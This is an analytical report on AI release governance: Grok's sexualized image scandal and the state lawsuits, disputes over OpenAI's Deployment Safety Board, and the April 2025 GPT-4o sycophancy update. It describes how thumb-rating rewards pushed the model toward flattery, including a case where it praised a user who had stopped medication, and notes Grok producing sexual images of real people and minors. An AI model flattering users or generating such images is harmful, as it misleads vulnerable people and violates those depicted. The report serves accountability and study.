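Musk said in January that he knew of no naked pictures of minors made by Grok. "Literally zero," he said, as The Express Tribune's *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports. He also wrote that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts did something unexpected, xAI fixed the bug immediately. CCDH's estimate also counted children in swimwear or underwear, so his denial doesn't strictly contradict it. The denial is harder to reconcile with Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, which reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, found sexual imagery of children aged 11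 to 13 that people had made with Grok's app.

After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models that detect content harmful to children.

### Former employees and Devin Kim's lawsuit

By February 2026, half of xAI's founders had left. Musk wrote that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, which The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarizes. One said that many people had become disillusioned with the focus on sexual content and the lack of safety standards. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company", and claimed that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he regarded safety measures as censorship.

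"Zero safety" can't be literally true if xAI had even two people working on safety. The claim about Musk matters more because it is the most direct statement that the loosening came from him and not from employees trying to please him. But it comes from one anonymous person, and no message or meeting record has appeared to support it.

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and later led work on research tools for Grok. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court, alleging that he had repeatedly complained to his supervisors about safety. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation about safety.

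Kim mainly blames his supervisor, the xAI cofounder Jimmy Ba, who left the company in early 2026. He alleges that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026) quotes Kim's complaint, which alleges that around August 2025 Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 "in order to avoid legally required testing" in the European Union. If Kim can prove this, it would be a clear case of bypass, but by an executive below Musk.

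eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* reports that Kim's lawyers claim Ba ignored Musk's direction to follow the law. This seems to conflict with what The Verge's source said, although the lawyers and the source were talking about different dangers. Musk could have wanted xAI to obey testing laws and still regarded limits on sexual content as censorship. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the suit.

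In October 2026, Kim repeated his main claims at a New York City Council hearing. He testified that he had built systems used to train Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*. When asked about Kim's dismissal, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government relations at SpaceX, said, "I do not know about that incident." The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Kang does not report that Menin offered any proof, and a government relations manager might not know why an engineer lost his job a year earlier.

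Kim's evidence has limited bearing on the image scandal, because he says xAI fired him three months before the editing tool reached X, and the dangers he describes mostly concern weapons and untested models. It is more relevant to whether xAI tolerated objections. He says he tried to take his concerns above his supervisor, but xAI fired him before he could. A court could test this account against emails, calendar entries and whatever reason xAI recorded for firing him.

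### Regulators and the state lawsuits

Governments reacted to the images within days. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation and on January 16 ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing the material. He gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing in response, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). More than 30 attorneys general wrote to xAI that month. They demanded, among other things, that X users be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Maryland Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*. By late November, La Razón de México's *Demandan a SpaceX por imágenes sexuales* (2026)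 had reported more than a dozen lawsuits by people who said Grok had made sexual images of them without consent.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under consumer protection law on November 23, 2026, arguing that the companies had advertised safeguards they didn't have. Virginia alleges that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a lagging product. It cites Grok's published instructions, which included a direction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean someone was underage. These instructions are among the state's best evidence because anyone could read them. xAI chose to publish them, unlike the prompt changes it blamed on rogue employees in 2025.

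Oregon's allegations concern release review more directly. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the state says Grok lacked adequate red-teaming before release, adequate filters and independent outside testing. The state also cites reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to a national clearinghouse, which rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Some of the increase may reflect better detection or more public complaints, which weakens it as evidence.

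SpaceXSI replied that "Protecting children is non-negotiable". It blamed users who had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had tightened its protections promptly once users found ways around them, and that it now screens every prompt and checks every image. Some users did trade tricks for evading Grok's limits. But users didn't need tricks to put a stranger in a bikini before January 14, when X first announced a rule against it. Such tricks may explain the most explicit pictures, but they don't explain most of what the researchers counted.

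Rankin (2026) notes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that both lawsuits draw heavily on news investigations. They therefore add less independent evidence than their length might suggest. A state's claim that employees warned management may come from the same anonymous people who spoke to the press.

On December 1, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X, SpaceX and related companies. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that Grok made "dozens" of sexualized images of adults and children in the state. New Mexico says Grok would undress a person in a posted photograph at a stranger's request, "no matter how young that individual is".

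The state's case against Musk makes two main allegations. The first is that he and his companies ran Grok as a single business. The second, according to Faisal (2026) in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*, is that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned both xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such material, and that management dismissed or ignored them. The second allegation would fill part of the gap in the press accounts, because it includes warnings to Musk himself. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) points out that the state's announcement didn't include the dates of the warnings. The dates matter because only a warning before the December launch could have stopped it.

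*뉴멕시코주, 83쪽 소장으로 머스크·xAI 제소…그록 성적 이미지 책임 묻는다* (송, 2026), a Korean account of the complaint, describes the state's argument that deliberate design decisions caused the harm, not users defeating the safeguards. Besides the system prompt, New Mexico blames a feature that automatically rewrote users' requests. It alleges that this made harmful images more likely even when nobody had asked for anything illegal. If so, a reviewer who read only the users' requests would have missed the problem. 송 says the complaint doesn't identify the children or say how many there were. 송 reports no specific order from Musk to loosen a safeguard.

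Musk, xAI and SpaceX had not commented on the New Mexico suit when it was first reported, and Bot Mutiny had found no response from them by December 3.

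## OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

At xAI it is often unclear whether anyone had to approve the changes that went wrong, but OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board for reviewing powerful models before release. The disputes at OpenAI are about whether particular models and features went to this board for review, and whether Altman told his colleagues the truth about that.

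The safety board, which reviewed models, was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The directors oversaw the nonprofit that controlled the company, and they could hire and fire the chief executive.

Most of the evidence comes from a magazine investigation and a trial. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Late that month, a federal jury in Oakland, California, began hearing Musk v. Altman, in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. During the trial, which ran into May, former directors and executives testified under oath, several in recorded depositions.

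### What went before the safety board

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper it prepared for a summit in Britain. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the review process in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. For each review, staff prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The file could include results from red-teaming and from tests by outsiders.

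Microsoft then ran its own second review on the finished product and could add further safeguards, such as filters. It therefore helped judge OpenAI's models while also wanting them for Bing, its search engine.

Microsoft's paper doesn't name the safety board's members or explain what happened if they disagreed or said no. People at OpenAI later spoke of the review as a required step. But a company can require a review and still ignore the result, so it isn't clear that the board had the authority to block a release.

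The thresholds were also open to interpretation. An entirely new model clearly needed a review, but it was less clear whether a faster or cheaper version of an approved model did. Somebody had to decide, and a wrong decision could keep a model from ever reaching the reviewers.

### The features Altman said had approval

In late 2022, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4. Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman told the directors that features of the model had safety approval. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, looked into this and found that the most controversial features lacked approval.

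If the account is right, Altman gave the directors wrong information about a safety review, but he may not have known it was wrong. He might have repeated a subordinate's careless summary, or heard that the reviewers had approved some features and assumed they had approved all of them. Comparing the safety board's decisions with whatever his staff had told him could settle the question. Toner was well placed to know what she had found, but she later voted to fire Altman and lost her seat as a director when he returned.

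In a passage that the blogger Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Farrow and Marantz wrote that the internal memos they had obtained contained no "smoking gun". The memos described many alleged deceptions, each of which might "in isolation, be greeted with a shrug".

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It is unclear whether the disputed features had passed review by then. When The Verge asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he said, "That will be a better question for them."

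### The test in India

Also in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had reviewed it. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes the New Yorker investigation, these users didn't know they were getting the new model. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. In June 2023, Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* had already relayed a similar claim from the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. The two reports may describe the same warning.

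In the New Yorker account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and a director since 2018, learned of the test from an employee who stopped her on her way out of a meeting to ask about a "breach" in India. Farrow and Marantz wrote that Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the two reporters, "It just was kind of completely ignored."

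Microsoft first denied the story through a spokesman, Frank Shaw, but later confirmed the test, as Madhyamam also recounts. The admission was embarrassing, which makes it strong evidence that the test took place.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the court that Microsoft had deployed the model before the safety board evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think this model was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Her concern was reasonable, because a company that skips the review for a fairly harmless model has less reason to expect people to wait for a review when a model is dangerous.

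Microsoft bypassed the review, and if OpenAI had advised against the test, Microsoft ignored that advice too. These accounts don't describe Altman ordering or approving the test, but he is criticized for not telling the board about it. He may have considered it minor, or Microsoft's responsibility, but the directors could hardly oversee the safety of OpenAI's models if nobody told them when one had reached the public without review.

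Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to the public in February 2023. In its paper later that year, Microsoft wrote that it had tested the model extensively with OpenAI before a limited preview, and listed GPT-4 among the models the safety board had reviewed. Both statements can be true if the review came after the Indian test. But Microsoft's description of the safety board doesn't mention India, so anyone relying on it would think the process had worked as designed.

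### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

The third dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. In a video deposition that the jury saw on May 6, 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the safety board. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

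Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. Peters doesn't name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, based on the New Yorker investigation. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023.

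Murati's testimony is the best evidence in any of the three disputes, because she was describing her own conversations under oath. It still depends on what Kwon told her. He might have given Altman a narrow legal answer, for instance that no contract required a review, and Altman might then have passed it on as permission to skip the review. Murati called the difference between the two men's accounts a "misalignment", which could mean either a misunderstanding or a lie.

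Murati's complaint also appears in a 2023 memo by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors. The 52-page memo about Altman's conduct has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyers in October 2025 that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. The memo and the testimony therefore both have Murati as their source, but the memo does show that her complaint dates from 2023, before Musk sued.

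Sutskever also said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge".

Other versions of the story came up at the trial. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Murati's account contradicts this, and she was there, whereas Molo was stating what he hoped to prove. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* says McCauley testified that Altman made the false statement about the lawyers before GPT-4 Turbo's "launch in India". The Indian test involved an early GPT-4 a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out, so that account probably conflates two events.

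Altman testified on May 12. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he rejected Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", and Musk's side attacked his honesty in cross-examination, using the statements of Murati, Sutskever and Toner.

### False information and overruled objections

In late 2022 and again with GPT-4 Turbo, Altman allegedly gave people a false account of the safety board's review, which could have stopped them from objecting. None of these three episodes is a clear case of him overruling the board.

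This failure is in one way worse than an executive overruling reviewers, because overruling them leaves a record of the disagreement that directors can ask about. If Murati had believed what Altman told her, GPT-4 Turbo might have skipped the safety board without anyone writing an objection, and anyone who looked into the release later would have found no sign of a dispute.

Reviewers who never receive the model need a written record of each approval or exemption, signed by whoever had the authority to grant it, that people can check for themselves. Power to block a release does not help them. Toner and Murati both discovered the problem by checking what Altman had told them. This took no special powers, although an employee with less standing than a director or a chief technology officer might not have dared to do it.

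A record of approvals would have been less useful in the India case, because the directors had no statement to check against it. OpenAI would have needed a rule requiring someone other than the chief executive to tell the directors about a missed review. Instead, an employee mentioned it to them in passing.

A lie is also harder to prove than an override, because proving it requires evidence that the speaker knew the truth. Neither Toner's discovery nor Murati's testimony fully provides that evidence.

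### The firing and Altman's return

By autumn 2023, the directors' doubts went well beyond the safety board. According to TechCrunch, Altman had not told them in 2022 that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but other former directors made the same complaint.

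McCauley told the court that the directors oversaw the business mainly by relying on what its leaders told them. She said they no longer had much confidence that they were getting enough accurate information to make decisions.

Sutskever's memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever was afraid it would leak, so he sent it by disappearing email to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever testified that he wanted the directors to dismiss Altman.

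The directors removed Altman on November 17. Much of the evidence against him had come from Murati, but she became interim chief executive and soon began working to bring him back. When he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese account of a later interview with Murati. Within days, Altman was chief executive again, and Toner and McCauley had left the board.

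Signing the letter did not mean that an employee thought Altman had been honest. Campbell signed it despite her worries about how OpenAI was treating safety. She told the jury that she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of the firing, but maintained that he had not always been truthful with her. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing came during a tender offer in which they could sell their shares.

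Executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That was a coherent position for the director of a charity meant to benefit humanity, but the staff could leave for Microsoft and continue similar work there, so destroying OpenAI might not have made anyone safer. Sutskever thought at the time that destroying the company would definitely not serve the mission.

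The directors had undisputed legal power to fire the chief executive, but that was not enough to make the firing last, because they depended on employees who could leave and on a partner ready to hire them. Firing a chief executive is also a poor way to control individual releases. The firing came about a year after the Indian test, and directors can't stop a release they hear about only afterwards.

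Still, another board might have succeeded. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. The directors gave staff only a vague reason for the firing. If they had presented the evidence about the safety reviews and had a willing successor ready, more employees might have accepted the decision. With only one case, it is impossible to say how much of the failure came from OpenAI's structure and how much from how these directors handled the firing.

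In December 2023, OpenAI published a plan that addressed part of this problem. Executives decide whether to release a model, but the directors can reverse their decision, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*. The directors can therefore object to one model without firing anyone. OpenAI (2025) has since described a committee of directors that oversees major releases, but the directors still have to learn about a problem in time to act on it.

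### An inquiry without a report

After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated why he had been fired. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but no report. It attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety.

That distinction is not entirely clear, because the directors had stopped trusting, among other things, what Altman told them about safety reviews. TechCrunch lists the Indian test among the warning signs that led to the firing.

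WilmerHale gave directors its findings orally. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received these briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called that "an absolute, outright lie". The source is anonymous and Altman stated only a belief, so the exchange doesn't establish that he deliberately misled anyone. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by publishing a report. Mowshowitz concluded that the investigation was "mostly fake" and looked only at narrow questions of possible crime. Outsiders can't check that conclusion or OpenAI's summary without a report.

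### Musk's lawsuit and its outcome

Musk helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024, and owns one of its competitors, xAI. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he also asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and remove Altman. Any of these outcomes would have hurt OpenAI, which argued that the suit's main purpose was to hurt a competitor.

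Musk's record weakens him as a critic of OpenAI's safety. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* quotes him agreeing under oath that being a for-profit company creates some safety risk, and that xAI has that risk too. Campbell, a witness for Musk's side, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Musk's motives matter less for judging what the witnesses said. His lawyers chose whom to call and what to ask, so the jury heard a selection of the worst episodes. But Musk didn't create the 2023 memo, and Microsoft confirmed the Indian test outside his case. Some witnesses had their own interests. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the fight with Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*,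 wrote that Murati's messages from the week of Altman's firing "mostly confuse her own story". That is a reason to be cautious about her account of her part in the firing, but it doesn't bear directly on her conversation with Kwon.

Musk also hired an expert, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who charged $1,500 an hour. Schizer said a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question based on Molo's version of events, so his opinion is not evidence that Altman did either.

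On May 18, 2026, the jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims, finding unanimously that he had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to Fortune's report on the verdict (2026). It also did not decide whether Altman had lied about the safety board, which was never the legal question. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

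## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The disputes over the safety board were about models that might skip review. Reviewers did see this model, and some noticed that something was wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in a trial had liked it. No public account describes an order from Altman, so this is a case of OpenAI overriding reviewers' concerns without an order from its chief executive.

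### OpenAI's checks

On May 2, a week after the release, OpenAI described its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them regardless of the facts.

| Check | What it involved | Could it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for math, coding, chat and personality | Not described as blocking |
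| Expert "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talked to the model and judged how it felt | No, the testers only advised |
| Safety evaluations | Tests mostly for direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
| Frontier-risk checks | Tests of the most powerful models for severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Yes, above a set risk score |
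| Red teaming | Insiders and outsiders tried to break frontier models and risky new products | Grouped with the blocking safety evaluations, but with no stated threshold |
| A/B tests | A small number of users got the new model, and OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage | Not described as blocking |

The risk score comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which says the company could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that OpenAI revised its framework ten days before the update and said it would consider releasing "high risk" models. Neither version would have caught this problem, since a model can flatter users, for example by praising a terrible business plan, without being useful for making weapons.

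The checks that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, which can hurt users who have done nothing wrong. The company did test for invented facts and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback.

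### How a thumbs-up can reward flattery

OpenAI trained the update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, with different weights. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

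During training, a model writes new answers that no user has rated, so a company can train a second model to predict the ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that predicts whether a user would give an answer a "love" reaction, then combines that prediction with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its own user-feedback signal.

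Ratings can favor flattery simply because of when people give them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in use, reports that people typically click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and wishing them good night. A model trained on those clicks learns to favor pleasantries. People also tend not to click the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, even if the question was the right one to ask.

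Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. Using invented numbers, say the main reward signal gives a frank answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering answer 5, while the thumbs signal gives the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| Setup | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% main signal, 40% thumbs | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Same weights, plus memory | 6.8 | 7.0 |

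In the second row, the frank answer scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, and the flattering one scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6. The frank answer's lead has shrunk from 3 points to 0.2, but training still favors it. In the third row, the model can also remember earlier conversations, so it can flatter the user more personally. This raises the flattering answer's thumbs score from 9 to 10 and its total to 7.0, so training now favors flattery. Rewarding thumbs was not enough to cause this without memory, and memory would not have changed the scores if the company had not rewarded thumbs.

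In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial, but that together they may have weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. OpenAI evaluated the combined model as well as the separate changes, but did not include a test for flattery.

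The system prompt may have made the flattery worse. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he said was the original prompt, which told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe". This fits McLaughlin's statement but isn't proof.

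### The decision to ship

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. By OpenAI's account, some testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back based on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," OpenAI wrote. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

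The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. Users would probably have rated it well whether or not it gave them good advice.

Still, the decision to release the update is easier to criticize in hindsight. Testers probably often find a new version a bit odd, and OpenAI hasn't said how many of their complaints point to a real problem. If most don't, a company that stopped for every complaint would hold back many good updates.

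OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained right away. ChatGPT told one that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Another claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

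### What the New York Times found

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions, picked the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tried those on users. One version, called HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track, but not mentioned that this version brought people back more often.

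Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member said the team had found that HH felt off. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the Slack channel predated the release but don't give its date. The dates on the messages could settle the timing. OpenAI might also have meant only that no formal test report used the word. If the employees are right, the testers had named the problem before launch, and OpenAI understated how clear the warning was.

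The investigation doesn't establish who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but the reporters don't describe him overruling Model Behavior. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". This shows that he supported the release, but not that he had heard the objections. He had an earlier sign of trouble in March, when he and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

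Whether this was an override depends on what the Model Behavior team told the people in charge. If the team advised against releasing HH, someone with more authority overrode it, and nobody has publicly named that person. If the team only said the model seemed odd and left the choice to others, there was no clear objection to override. OpenAI's files may show what the team said. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company on June 12, 2026, for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects.

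The Times reporting also makes the rollback look less complete. OpenAI said it had returned users to a version with "more balanced" behavior. That version was GG, released in late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better at math, science and coding than the version before it. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH, the withdrawn update, was live for less than a week, so it probably explains few of those crises.

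### The promised changes

In its first, shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On May 2 it went further and said it would treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

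- add sycophancy tests to its release process, something Anthropic had developed in 2022;
- give expert testers' impressions more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some models before release;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI didn't say who could use the new power to block a launch. If the Model Behavior team can recommend a block but the head of ChatGPT still decides, the team is still only an adviser. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

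Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5, released in August 2025, with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. This is good evidence that OpenAI worked on the problem, but the company could have improved the model without giving its reviewers more authority.

### The first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024

OpenAI's leaders were more directly involved in an earlier dispute about the same model. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic dangers before GPT-4o's first release, according to three anonymous people. The company's leaders had set a launch date in May, and the staff were pressured to meet it. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers squeezed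 the work into one week despite complaints from employees.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. An unnamed representative of the testing team said that a week had been enough but was "not the best way to do it". In April 2024 he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Employees had expected the model to pass. These accounts describe a hurried review with a fixed deadline, but none describes anyone ignoring a danger that a reviewer had found.

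The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman moved up the 2024 launch to compete with Google, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Tech Policy Press reports that they also allege he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. If proven, that would be an override by the chief executive. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation, then quotes an employee's remark about the party. The remark is the anonymous quotation from the Post and doesn't mention Altman.

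OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Families' suits against the company were still before a San Francisco court on December 1, 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, so the claim about Altman remains an allegation.

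### User numbers and the founder's responsibility

Even if Altman gave no order in April 2025, OpenAI's leaders influenced the result by deciding what to measure. Turley told the Times that OpenAI hired a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial at the time. Two years later, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Once a company accepts such a measure, a manager can ship the version that scores best without asking the chief executive, and a tester who disagrees has only an impression to offer as evidence.

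Musk reportedly promoted a measure of this kind, "user active seconds", in person at xAI. At OpenAI, the evidence for April 2025 points to Turley and the product team, but Altman later pushed in the same direction. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman also said ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, and announced an adult mode. In December he sent staff a memo calling for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. He was asking for more use of the kind of data that had contributed to the April failure, but this wasn't an instruction to flatter people, since user signals can also reveal wrong answers.

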